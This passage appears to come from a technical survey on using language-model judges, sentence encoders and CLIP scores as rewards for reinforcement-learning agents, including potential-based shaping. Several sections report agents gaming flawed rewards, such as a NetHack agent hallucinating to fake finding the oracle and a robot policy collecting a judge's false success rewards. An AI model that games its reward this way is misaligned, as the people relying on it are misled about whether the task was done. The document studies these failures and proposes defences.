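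Most of these objectives, such as "Alice gets more points than Bob", would fit in one line of code, so the main results have the same weakness as the drag experiment. A pilot study with ten people partly avoids it, because participants could use their own negotiating style, such as "polite", for which nobody had a formula. Each participant chose a style and explained three examples. They rated the resulting agents 3.7 out of 5 for fit with the style, compared with 1.6 for agents trained on the reversed labels. That baseline is easy to beat, though, because those agents were trained to do the opposite.

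A yes-or-no reward gives a controller little information about whether it is getting closer to its goal. If the question is whether a pendulum is upright, the answer is no at both 0.5 and 3.0 radians, so the reward is the same across nearly the whole swing. Kwon and colleagues suggested using the model's probability for each word as a graded reward. *OpenREAD* (2025) similarly trains a driving model with a judge that returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that an answer matches a reference. The judge grades answers to questions about driving, though, not the car's movements.

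### Marks, preferences and embeddings on the same tasks

*On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of getting a reward from a language model. In the direct method, the model scores the current observation from 0 to 5 for progress. In the preference method, the model picks which of two observations shows more progress, and a separate network learns a reward from many of these choices. The other two methods use cosine similarity and generated reward code.

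The tasks came from four domains: awkward web forms, the word game Wordle, the long dungeon game NetHack, and a simulated robot arm seen through a camera. Agents received no other reward, and each result is the average of ten training runs. Only the preference method worked in all four domains. Direct marks did nearly as well as the preference method on the web forms but much worse in NetHack, and cosine similarity did worst overall.

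The comparison is somewhat unfair to cosine similarity because the text encoder was very small and compared raw observations, such as a page's HTML, with a task description. Liang and colleagues' templates put the goal and the state in matching form, which suits an encoder much better. The result is therefore good evidence against comparing embeddings without a describer, but weak evidence against the pendulum and drag templates.

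The preference agents also averaged 89.9 on a normalised scale, against 86.3 for agents trained on human-designed rewards. But the robot results in that average relied on a judge that had received extra training. Without that training, agents swept an object into its target in only 15 per cent of attempts. Training the judge on about a hundred images captioned by GPT-4o was enough for a large improvement.

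Direct marks may have done worse because they are coarse. If a judge answers in whole numbers from 0 to 5, it sorts states into only six levels, which limits τ just as the six drag phrases did. Choosing between two states does not limit τ in this way.

Judging also seems to require less knowledge than acting. When Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the actions, it did well only on the web forms. A model asked to write out what the agent would observe next was right 65 per cent of the time on the web forms, 28 per cent in Wordle and never in NetHack.

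### From preferences to a number

The preference method for game text comes from Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*. NetHack prints a short message, such as "The door opens.", on 10 to 20 per cent of its screens. Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, read pairs of these messages and answered 1, 2 or neither. A small network then learned to give each message a reward r. For a pair with rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that the judge prefers the first is

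P₁ = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂))

and P₂ = 1 − P₁. Training adjusts the network to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

- −log P₁ if the judge chose 1
- −log P₂ if the judge chose 2
- −½·(log P₁ + log P₂) if the judge chose neither

Suppose the network currently gives two messages rewards of 2 and 1, so P₁ is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the judge chose the first message and 1.31 if it chose the second, so choosing the second pushes the rewards strongly towards the opposite order. If the judge answered "neither", the loss is 0.81, and making the rewards equal lowers it to 0.69.

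The learned reward gives every message a single number, so it always has a consistent order, even if the judge's choices are circular. This is attractive for control because a judge that reliably picked the smaller of two angle errors would give a reward that rises all the way to the upright position, which no cosine in the earlier experiments guaranteed. However, neither of Klissarov's papers tests the method on states written as numbers, and generative models' similarity ratings for integers depend partly on their digits, as encoders' scores do.

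Preferences also convey little beyond the order. If the judge picks one state over another 90 per cent of the time, the loss is lowest when their rewards differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. At 60 per cent, the best difference is about 0.4. The gap therefore measures how consistently the judge tells the states apart, which may have little to do with how much they differ physically. If the judge is unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and where the gap stops depends on details of the network's training. Adding a constant to every reward leaves P₁ unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, but someone still has to choose it for tasks that can end early.

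In NetHack, an agent could keep collecting the same reward by repeating one event. Klissarov and colleagues therefore set low rewards to zero and divided the rest by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. The second time "The door opens." appears, the agent earns an eighth of the reward it earned the first time. Dividing by N³ would fail in a balancing task, because the agent should produce the same description at every step and its reward would shrink each time it did.

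Agents trained on the preferences alone reached higher game scores than agents trained on the score itself. The score rewards a quick descent into the dungeon, where a weak character soon dies, while agents trained on the preferences practised fighting more and lived longer. Changing one sentence of the prompt also changed the agent's behaviour. One version collected 106 per cent more gold, and another killed 150 per cent more monsters.

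Part of the success may come from rewarding useful steps before they produce results. In a small door-and-key task, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues found that the learned reward rose when the agent picked up the key. In three of their domains, such rewards also correlated more closely with an agent's estimate of future return (its value function) than with the task's own reward. A judge that accounted for how swing-ups work could similarly reward a low pendulum for its speed, which the standard formula penalises.

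### How closely a judge follows progress

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, tested judges and encoders on the same 2,454 recorded episodes. The episodes come from five text environments, including household chores, online shopping and block stacking, and every step has a reference reward between 0 and 1. Their measure is based on Pearson's correlation ρ_P, which shows how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line:

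D = √(1 − ρ_P) / √2

A perfect reward has D = 0, and an unrelated one has D = 0.71. Unlike τ, D accounts for the size of the differences. The last column below converts each average distance back into an approximate correlation.

| Source of the reward | D | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, raw text | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| Encoder, summary of the state | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Judge, Qwen3-14B without reasoning | 0.42 | 0.64 |
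| Judge, Qwen3-14B with reasoning | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Judge, gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 0.32 | 0.79 |
| Encoder, objects and attributes | 0.30 | 0.82 |

Language-model judges did far better than an encoder on raw text. But the encoder did better than the judges once a language model had split each state and goal into objects with separate attributes, such as a mug and its location, so that the encoder compared only matching pieces. This doesn't save computation, since it also needs a generative model at every step. Shen and colleagues call the judges' rewards "discrete and volatile", while similarities between small pieces change more gradually.

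The reference reward is itself rough. On successful episodes, it is the fraction of the expert's steps completed, so walking to a cupboard counts as much as opening it. Some of the judges' apparent errors may be reasonable differences in how much weight each step gets.

A judge can also fail by giving nearly everything the same mark. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves, for a common way of training language models, that a mark that never varies adds no information about which attempt is better. This is another plateau, and it could arise in control if a judge rated every state of an untrained agent 0 out of 10.

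### Turning people's comments into labels

A language model can also interpret a person's feedback instead of judging the agent itself. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) recruited 26 people to watch an agent cross a grid. Unlike the agent, the participants could see the correct path. They typed comments such as "Go above the clock", and GPT-4o turned each comment into a list of squares labelled good or bad.

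The agent kept two counts for each square, a for good labels and b for bad ones. Both started at 0.5, and the agent used a/(a + b) as the expected reward. One good label raises this from 0.5 to 0.75, and a later bad label brings it back to 0.5, so later comments can limit the effect of a wrong label. After each comment, the agent planned the best ten-step path under the new rewards.

When people had guidelines on how to phrase their comments, four rounds cut the average error to about a third of its initial value. The agent followed the correct path exactly in 25.5 per cent of these experiments, about the same as the 25.0 per cent for simulated agents that received the true label of every square they visited. No agent followed the path exactly when people chose between two paths, when the model scored only a comment's overall sentiment, or when people commented without guidelines. With guidelines,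 about 71 per cent of the labels were right, compared with 64 per cent of labels derived from choices between paths.

After the first round, the comments worked better than the true labels, because a person can point to a square the agent has never visited. In a simulated arm-reaching task, ten comments raised the reward by 40 per cent, though an agent with the true reward did better.

The guidelines mattered a great deal. They told people to name specific places or steps and not to mention the path or earlier attempts, because the model could not see them. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also had to write a new system prompt for each environment. Some of the effort of reward engineering therefore shifted to writing text for the model.

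### A mark for every driving decision

Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, had a language model score every action in a highway simulator. The prompt gave the car's speed and its time to collision in the current lane, before and after the action. The model had to mark the action from 0 to 10, with priority on avoiding collisions, then on driving at about 30 metres per second "if safe". The two models used, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, were small enough to run on a single graphics card. Their marks were used for reward shaping, supplementing the simulator's own reward rather than replacing it.

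These are the highway results after 50,000 training steps. A speed score of 0 means an average of 20 metres per second or less, and 1 means 30 or more.

| Reward | Judge | Runs without a collision | Speed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | none | 89% | 0.68 |
| Averaged with the mark | Qwen3-14B | 57% | 0.78 |
| Centred mark added | Qwen3-14B | 80% | 0.70 |
| Averaged with the mark | Gemma3-12B | 99% | 0.26 |
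| Centred mark added | Gemma3-12B | 97% | 0.22 |

Averaging and centring appear to be the same design, although Anvar and colleagues treat them as different. Let R be the simulator's reward and s the mark divided by 10. Averaging gives (R + s)/2. Centring subtracts 0.5 from s, adds R, and rescales the sum from the range −0.5 to 1.5 to the range 0 to 1. The result is (R + s − 0.5 + 0.5)/2, which is also (R + s)/2. The two Qwen3 agents therefore had the same reward, and the 23-point difference in their safety must come mostly from luck in training.

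The difference between the judges is more convincing. Across all the designs, training lengths and road layouts, Gemma3's agents were slower than Qwen3's in 17 of 18 comparisons. Both models had the same prompt and stated priorities but traded speed against safety differently. Anvar and colleagues describe a general bias towards caution. That fits Gemma3 well, but both Qwen3 agents in the table drove faster than the baseline. The simulator also favours caution, because the surrounding traffic pulls away from a slow car, making a collision less likely.

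### Noise and wording

A judge may give the same state different marks on different calls. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, defines judge noise as the variance of repeated marks for one answer and compares it with the spread of marks between answers. The same comparison would work for control. Suppose repeated marks for one pendulum state had a standard deviation of 0.5, and the marks for neighbouring states differed by 0.1 on average. The engineer would need to average 25 calls per state to reduce the noise to the size of that difference.

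Averaging helps in practice. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) raised accuracy on a test of judging text answers by 13.5 points, to 85.8 per cent, by averaging scores from several calls and adding task-specific criteria to the prompt. Adding the criteria costs almost nothing, whereas averaging multiplies the number of calls.

The way a prompt is written can affect a judge's scores more than the randomness setting does. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tests judges on software agents' tool use. Changing the randomness setting moved one judge's overall alignment score by at most 0.6 points over 3,771 records. A different prompt format moved the score by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and agent, though the effect varied between pairings. A learning agent would probably meet more noise than the 0.6 points suggest, because random errors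 in individual marks largely cancel out over thousands of records.

Kwon and colleagues tested how wording affected labelling accuracy for the stubborn negotiator. Replacing "stubborn" with synonyms, one of them the rare word "froward", lowered accuracy from 97 to 91 per cent, and changing the explanations of the examples lowered it to 79. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) finds that when models judge robots from images, paraphrasing the instruction can reverse the verdict on the same movement.

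Small changes in a reward can also greatly change what an agent learns. Klissarov and colleagues reworded the *Motif* prompt while keeping its meaning, and trained agents to find a character called the oracle deep in the dungeon. The agents also received the game's own reward for reaching it. Agents trained with the new wording went down and looked for the oracle, while those trained with the original wording stayed near the top, killed a particular monster and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations. They then waited until another monster looked like the oracle to them, which the game counted as success.

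### Agents that exploit the judge

The hallucinating agent fooled the game's success check rather than the language model, but *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a case in which the judge itself was at fault. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, watched a simulated robot try to assemble a nut and gave a reward of 1 or 0. It often reported success too early. A policy trained only on these rewards learned to collect the false ones and never solved the task.

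Models built for robots make such mistakes too. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed partly to estimate progress. The model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer, and 5 out of 5 to one that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged.

Marking successes too low slows learning, but marking failures too high can teach the agent to fail. If a judge wrongly accepts a random 2 per cent of failed attempts, an agent that always fails earns 2 per cent of the full reward on average and still gains by learning the task. But if that 2 per cent consists of one kind of failure that the judge always accepts, the agent can learn to produce it every time and earn the full reward. High average accuracy does not prevent this, nor does averaging repeated calls, because the judge makes the same mistake each time. The best defence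 is to check a sample of the highest-scoring behaviour by hand or with a physical measurement throughout training, because the errors that matter are in the states the agent has learned to seek.

### What a judge adds to a cosine, and at what price

A judge can apply a condition such as a numerical limit. When the user's limit was 30 per cent, Kwon and colleagues' judges could distinguish a 25 per cent offer from a 35 per cent one, whereas most encoders do little better than chance with such thresholds. A judge can also check a whole history for something that should not happen, such as a repeated proposal, which the "versatile" negotiating style ruled out. No description of a single state could show that repetition. A judge probably also has an advantage with negated goals such as "the arm should not touch the wall", but none of these studies tests one directly.

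One can also explain a convention to the judge in its prompt. When Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues changed the meaning of the colours in Wordle, the judge's preferences correlated poorly with good play. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored the correlation. For the pendulum, one line could state that an angle of zero means upright, which an encoder would have to infer.

The case for using a language model as the judge is weaker when goals conflict. A prompt can rank safety above speed, but the highway results show that the model's judgements still determine how much speed the agent gives up. An engineer who needs a particular balance would have to adjust the prompt and retrain the agent, much as with a numerical weight.

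The time required depends on how often training calls the language model. At one second per call, marking each of 50,000 driving steps takes 14 hours. The preference method avoids this delay by using the language model only before training, to judge a sample of observations. The small reward network then does the scoring during training. However, the agent may later reach states unlike those in the sample. In one NetHack experiment, performance collapsed when Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues collected all preferences in advance instead of during training.

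The engineer can store every verdict if the describer can produce only a small number of different sentences. The Burgers task has about 120, and scoring them all would take between 2 and 20 minutes at one to ten seconds per call. Comparing all 7,140 pairs would take between 2 and 20 hours. But in that task the judge could at best recover an order that the norm already gives. The time is easier to justify for an objective like polite negotiation, which has no such number to sort by.

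## Describing the state with captions or camera images

The templates in the pendulum and fluid tasks work because the simulator supplies the angle, drag or velocity. A robot closing a drawer often has only a record of its actions and a camera image. Researchers have built state descriptions from both. This removes the need to measure the physical objective, but it also introduces the risk that the description is wrong.

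### Matching an instruction to a record of actions

In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) built an early system, LEARN, for *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player climbs ladders, jumps over skulls and collects keys. They cut recordings of human play into 2,708 three-second clips and paid online workers to write instructions for them, such as "climb down the ladder". They then trained a network on these to estimate the probability that an instruction fits a stretch of play. The network's only inputs are the instruction and the fraction of time steps spent on each of the game's 18 actions.

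LEARN's score is the probability that the two match minus the probability that they don't. At each step, the agent earns the discounted change in this score, plus the game's own reward of 1 for reaching the target. Over 15 tasks, agents with both rewards averaged 1,529 successes in 500,000 steps, compared with 903 for agents with only the game's reward. The agents with both rewards learned faster on 11 tasks and more slowly on one.

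To see which actions the language reward encouraged, Goyal and colleagues computed Spearman's ρ between the frequency of each action and LEARN's prediction. These are three of the instructions:

| Instruction | Down | Left | Right | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| climb down the ladder | 0.07 | −0.55 | −0.61 | −0.58 |
| go to the left and then go down the ladder | 0.36 | 0.28 | −0.31 | −0.26 |
| go down the rope and to the bottom | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

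The last instruction comes from the task where the language reward slowed learning. It mentions only downward movement, but the score rose more with steps to the left and right. In the first row, moving down hardly correlates with the score, so the reward must have helped mainly by discouraging other moves.

Even a good correlation here would not show that the agent acts in the right place or order. "Jump, then go down" and "go down, then jump" produce the same fractions. LEARN also receives no information about objects, so it cannot detect whether the agent has avoided a skull.

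### Rewarding a caption above a threshold

A caption of what has just happened can mention objects. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, used such captions in ELLM, a method for exploring without a fixed task. They tested it mainly in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. A language model reads a list of what the agent can see and carries, and suggests goals such as "chop tree". A captioner describes each transition, meaning the change from one step to the next. A sentence encoder then compares the caption with every suggestion:

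Δ = the largest of cos(E(c), E(g₁)), …, cos(E(c), E(g_k))

r = Δ if Δ > T, and r = 0 otherwise

Here c is the caption, g₁ to g_k are the suggested goals, E is the encoder and T is the threshold.

The threshold stops the agent from accumulating reward through weak matches. Suppose the goal is "chop tree" and the caption "drink water" has a similarity of 0.3 to it. Without a threshold, drinking 100 times would earn 30, while chopping the tree once would earn about 1. With a threshold T of 0.9, drinking earns nothing. Walking towards the tree also earns nothing, so the reward is nearly binary. This suits a game in which a single action completes a goal, but not a pendulum swing-up.

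ELLM also rewards each goal only once per episode. Without this rule, the agent kept repeating a few easy goals. With it, the agent unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode. An agent rewarded for exactly the sensible goals unlocked nine, and agents rewarded only for novelty unlocked fewer than three.

In these runs the captions came from the simulator, which had a fixed phrase for each action. Du and colleagues then trained a captioner on 847 human and 900 synthetic labels. Because people phrase things in many ways, the researchers lowered T to 0.5. The reward now missed 11 per cent of real achievements on average. It missed all cases of chopping grass, because people had described the result (a collected sapling) and not the action. False rewards were more common, especially between achievements that shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". An agent that chopped a tree often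 also received the reward for chopping grass.

ELLM's results got worse with this captioner but remained fairly good. However, the captioner still had help from the simulator, which provided the agent's inventory and a list of nearby objects along with the images, and it described only actions that had succeeded.

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used three games where success is rare to test Pixl2R, a successor to LEARN that replaces its action record with the current video frame, and a version of ELLM with instructions written by experts. Neither beat plain PPO in any of the games. In a navigation game, Pixl2R scored 12.4 and the ELLM version scored 19.4, compared with 24.9 for plain PPO and 55.5 for an agent with a bonus for exploring. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received language rewards for falling off cliffs.

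Huang and colleagues attribute this to false positives. The similarity stayed high when they negated the instruction, reversed the recording or swapped the order of two sub-tasks. In a controlled comparison, adding small false rewards to part of the map did more harm than removing true rewards.

Their remedy gives a reward only once, when the similarity passes a high threshold, and gives smaller rewards for instructions that trigger often. Combined with the exploration bonus, it raised the Pixl2R agent's score in *Montezuma's Revenge* to 0.27, from 0.17 for the bonus alone. In Crafter, the same combination scored 11.0, compared with 19.7 for the bonus alone. They concede that such long tasks with rare rewards may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

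### Comparing a camera image with a sentence

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, removes the need to caption the camera image. It has one encoder for images and one for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used the cosine similarity between the vectors for the camera image and a goal sentence as an agent's only reward.

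Much of an image has nothing to do with the goal, so they added an optional correction. The designer writes a second, neutral sentence, such as "a humanoid robot" to go with the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward is then

r = 1 − ½·‖α·p + (1 − α)·s − g‖²

where s is the embedding of the image and g that of the goal sentence, both scaled to length 1. The point p is the one closest to s on the straight line through the goal and baseline embeddings, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 this is the ordinary cosine, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2·cos(s, g). At α = 1 only the position along the line counts. A new floor colour that shifts the embedding at right angles to the line would then have no effect. Most intermediate values worked better than either extreme, presumably because the line misses some relevant information.

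One of the tests by Rocamonde and colleagues was balancing a pole on a cart, which closely resembles the pendulum task. They plotted the reward against the pole's angle and found that it peaked at upright, and agents trained on this reward solved the task. No one had to specify that zero degrees means upright, because the image shows the pole's position. However, a still image does not show speed, so a pole swinging through upright scores as well as a balanced one. The agent can still learn to balance, since only a balanced pole keeps the reward at its maximum.

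A simulated humanoid robot learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, from one sentence each, with a 100 per cent success rate. It managed "hands on hips" in 64 per cent of runs and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that crossed arms look too much like ordinary standing, and that the robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. One of the researchers judged the runs, so the figures are less objective than a measured angle.

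The simulation's appearance strongly affected the results. With the original graphics, the robot knelt in 36 per cent of runs. More realistic colours raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera position raised it to 100 per cent. A task with a car on a hill was unsolvable until the hill and the car had realistic textures.

Model size mattered even more. Of four CLIP models, the robot learned to kneel only with the largest, succeeding 100 per cent of the time against 0 for the other three. Yet the correlation between the reward and human labels improved smoothly with model size. The jump in success rate therefore came with only a modest gain in correlation, and the correlations did not indicate where it would occur. Its exact position is uncertain because each model had only two training runs.

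Google DeepMind researchers turned the CLIP score into a yes or no by comparing the goal with other goals. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) computed

p = e^(c₀/t) / (e^(c₀/t) + e^(c₁/t) + …)

where c₀ is the image's similarity to the goal, c₁ onwards are its similarities to alternatives, and t is a small constant. The reward is 1 if p exceeds a threshold. With t = 0.01 and similarities of 0.30 to the goal and 0.25 to a single alternative, p is 0.993. If the two similarities switch places, it is 0.007. The formula thus makes a clear decision out of a narrow gap, but the designer has to list suitable alternatives, and the agent again gets no credit for partial progress.

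Training agents only on this reward also raised their true reward, both in a simulated house and on an Android phone, and larger models again did better. Baumli and colleagues found that wording mattered too. For opening a phone app, "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]". CLIP learned from captions, which usually describe a picture rather than give an instruction.

### Robots that only look finished

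An image can resemble success before the task is done. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm with the CLIP score. When the task was to close a window, the arm moved near the window but stopped without touching the handle. When the task was to open a door, the arm moved to where its gripper would be after opening the door, but left the door shut. The score also followed progress only loosely during an expert's successful run at pressing a button.

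Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *MARVL* that the score for a similar run often fell as the arm neared the button. They also embedded images of five tasks, taken from three camera positions. The embeddings grouped by camera position rather than by task, so moving the camera could change the score more than doing the task.

Zhou and colleagues' solution fine-tunes CLIP on 500 images from several viewpoints, divides each task into stages, and emphasises progress along the line from each stage's starting image to its target image. On eight tasks, it did about as well as a hand-engineered reward that rises with progress. But the agent also received a success signal from the simulator, and the researchers collected the target images by hand, although they show that generative models can produce them. Much of the objective therefore came from images and the success signal instead of the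 goal sentence.

### Subtracting likeness to the first frame

Zhang and colleagues use no target images. Reward-Zero's score combines the goal sentence with the first image of the episode:

Φ = 0.7·cos(image, goal sentence) − 0.3·cos(image, first image)

The first term rises as the scene looks more like the goal. The second penalizes resemblance to the starting scene, so the score also rises as the scene changes.

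The penalty can also reward useless movement. In an invented example, the image's similarity to "The cabinet drawer is fully open" stays at 0.25 throughout. At the start, the likeness to the first image is 1, so Φ = 0.175 − 0.3 = −0.125. If the arm then swings away from the drawer and the likeness drops to 0.9, Φ rises to −0.095. Without the penalty, the similarity to the goal sentence would have to rise by about 0.04 to raise Φ as much.

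The benchmark mentioned earlier with the Burgers template uses four images from each of six episodes. Two episodes show opening a drawer, and there is one each of walking to a target, pushing a cube, stacking cubes and inserting a peg. The caption methods describe each image with a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and then use a sentence encoder to compare the description with the goal.

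| Method | Steps with a rise | Higher at end than start | Episodes rising throughout | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with first-image penalty | 13 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 5 ms |
| Caption, goal shown to captioner | 12 of 18 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 s |
| Caption, goal hidden | 12 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 2 s |
| Caption, completed actions only | 0 of 18 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 s |

A lead of one step in 18 is too small to separate CLIP from the two better caption methods. The penalty also makes this test easy for CLIP, because all the episodes are successful and leaving the starting position is always right in them. A score that always ranked the first image lowest and put the other three in random order would rise, on average, on 12 of the 18 steps and at every step of one episode. It would always end higher than it started, and it would rise on at least 13 steps 36 per cent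 of the time.

The caption methods had no such penalty to help them. Scores in random order would rise on nine steps on average, and on 12 or more only about 5 per cent of the time, so the captions evidently carried some information about progress. CLIP's score probably did too, since even the likeness to the first image should fall as a drawer gradually opens. Zhang and colleagues do not give a result for the goal sentence alone, which would show how much each term contributes.

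They argue that the penalty is acceptable because episodes always progress forward from the initial state. This is true of the benchmark's episodes, but an untrained agent also knocks cubes over and walks the wrong way, so a fairer benchmark would include failed episodes.

Even in successful episodes, the scores did not always rise steadily. Zhang and colleagues describe the scores for the drawer and walking tasks as reliably monotonic, but scores rose throughout in only two of the six episodes, and these tasks account for three.

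### Captions that report progress too early

The captioner sometimes described progress that had not happened, such as a peg being "partially inserted" when it was still lying on the table. No sentence encoder can correct this error, because an encoder should place a caption describing success close to the goal, even if the caption is false.

A related error occurred when the goal was phrased as an instruction, such as "Open the drawer by pulling the handle". The captioner repeated the instruction's words even when describing the first image, so the starting state scored well and the reward had little room to rise. Zhang and colleagues therefore phrased their goals as end states. Hiding the goal from the captioner prevents this repetition, but the caption may then omit the detail that matters for the goal.

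To make the captioner more careful, they prompted it to list only actions that were visibly complete, and to write "No actions completed" if unsure. It gave that answer for every image. Identical captions have identical embeddings, so the reward was constant throughout the task and provided no signal.

A larger captioner would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but speed is already a problem. At 2 seconds per image, captioning a million steps one after another would take 23 days.

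### A peg seven pixels wide

CLIP's errors on the peg have a simpler cause, which is low image resolution. The encoder takes 224-by-224-pixel images and divides them into 32-by-32-pixel patches. The peg is about 2 centimetres across, covers roughly 7 pixels and fits inside one patch. Each pixel therefore spans about 3 millimetres, so the last few millimetres of insertion hardly change the image.

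Zhang and colleagues suggest an encoder with patches of 16 by 16 pixels, but the peg would still fit inside one patch. A close-up camera should help more, because the peg would appear larger in the image. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a different group, recommends adding force and touch sensors for small changes such as precise alignment or early contact. Those sensors would bring back the physical measurements that camera images were meant to replace.

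### Adding the score to a hand-made reward

Zhang and colleagues publish training curves for one task, in which a simulated four-legged robot called ANYmal-C walks to a target. Over two million steps, PPO with Reward-Zero succeeded sooner and more often than PPO alone, and its updates were steadier. They do not state how many training runs each curve averages. Walking is one of the tasks with large visual changes, so the result does not show whether the score helps on tasks where it is weakest, such as the peg task.

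Both agents also received the hand-crafted reward, so the experiment did not test whether the score could replace it. The result is weak evidence that the score tracks progress because, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out, exploration, the policy's design and the environment also affect how well an agent learns.

It is not even clear which part of Reward-Zero helped. The full reward includes the score or its latest change, plus a completion bonus of roughly

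β / (1 + e^(−10·(Φ − 0.7)))

The bonus is meant to switch on near the goal, as Φ passes 0.7. That threshold may suit captions, whose similarity to the goal can approach 1. With images, Φ can reach 0.7 only if the image matches the goal sentence perfectly and has no similarity to the first image. At Φ = −0.1, a value like those in the drawer example, the bonus is 0.03 per cent of β, so with that threshold it would be practically zero throughout training. But changing β from 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.2 did affect learning, so the experiments may have used another threshold or applied β differently. The default β is also unclear, as it is 0.5 in the description of the method and 0.1 in the experiments.

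By default, training calculated the score only once every 25 steps, although the main advantage of a 5-millisecond calculation is that the agent can receive a score at every step.

*SOLE-R1* (2026) replaces the hand-engineered reward entirely. A model trained for the purpose takes video of the robot as input, reasons about each step and estimates how far the task has progressed. This estimate is the only reward. In tests on four simulators and a real robot, robots starting from random behaviour learned 24 tasks that the model had not been trained on, without demonstrations or a success signal. The model's rewards worked much better than those from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and were harder for agents to exploit.

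This is good evidence that a goal in words can replace a hand-engineered reward when a camera can capture the result. It does not support using plain cosine similarity as the reward, because the reward here came from a model specially trained to reason about video. *RoboReward* trained a model of this kind with eight billion parameters and used it to teach a real robot. The robot learned better than with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as with rewards from a person.

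## Adding a language score to a reward without changing the best policy

When a language score supplements an existing reward, as in Reward-Zero, errors in the score can draw the agent away from the original task. Potential-based shaping avoids this by adding the discounted change in the score to the reward, instead of the score itself. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that this doesn't change which policy is best, for any score of the state. The result therefore holds whether the score comes from a formula, a person or a language model, even if the score is badly wrong.

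### Why the added terms cancel

Let Φ(s) be the score, or potential, of state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor of the return. Over an episode from s₀ to s_T, each state in between affects two steps. The step into state s_t adds γ^t·Φ(s_t) to the discounted sum, and the step out of it subtracts the same amount. Only the first and last potentials remain:

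G′ = G − Φ(s₀) + γ^T·Φ(s_T)

Here G is the original return and G′ is the shaped return. If the last potential is zero, G′ = G − Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence its starting state, so shaping subtracts the same amount, on average, from every policy's return. If two policies have returns of 5 and 3 and Φ(s₀) is 100, their shaped returns are −95 and −97, and the first is still better by 2.

Let Q(s, a) be the best return the agent can get after taking action a in state s. With shaping, this becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action, so the best action in each state doesn't change.

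Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles. Its designers had rewarded it for moving towards the goal without penalising it for moving away, so each lap brought more reward. A potential-based reward would subtract on the second half of the circle whatever it had added on the first.

### What the theorem requires

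The shaping term must use the same discount factor as the return, or the score the agent gains on entering a state will not cancel the score it loses on leaving. The two also fail to cancel if the state's score changes between those steps, so *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a potential that stays fixed during training. A 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko extends the guarantee to changing potentials, provided that the agent loses the same score on leaving a state that it gained on entering. A language model that scores the same state 0.6 on one call and 0.7 on the next would break this rule, so the engineer should store each score and use it for both steps.

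In finite episodes, the potential of the last state must also be zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this includes a state where a time limit cuts the episode short. In a 200-step pendulum run with γ = 0.99, failing to set that potential to zero would leave 13 per cent of the final state's score in the return. Proofs for endless tasks don't need this condition, because an agent that stays in the final state for ever keeps receiving (γ − 1)·Φ(s_T). These small amounts add up to the missing −Φ(s_T), but a simulated episode ends before the agent receives them.

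### A progress score from a prompt

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) applies the theorem to a language model's estimate of progress. The model first splits a task into subgoals. It then reads a caption of the current state and rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal. The potential is this rating multiplied by a constant c.

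They check the guarantee on a task with three states and γ = 0.9. "Forward" moves the agent from s₀ to s₁ and from s₁ to s₂, where the episode ends. "Stay" gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to s₀. The only positive reward is 1, for reaching s₂, so going forward twice has a value of 0 + 0.9·1 = 0.90.

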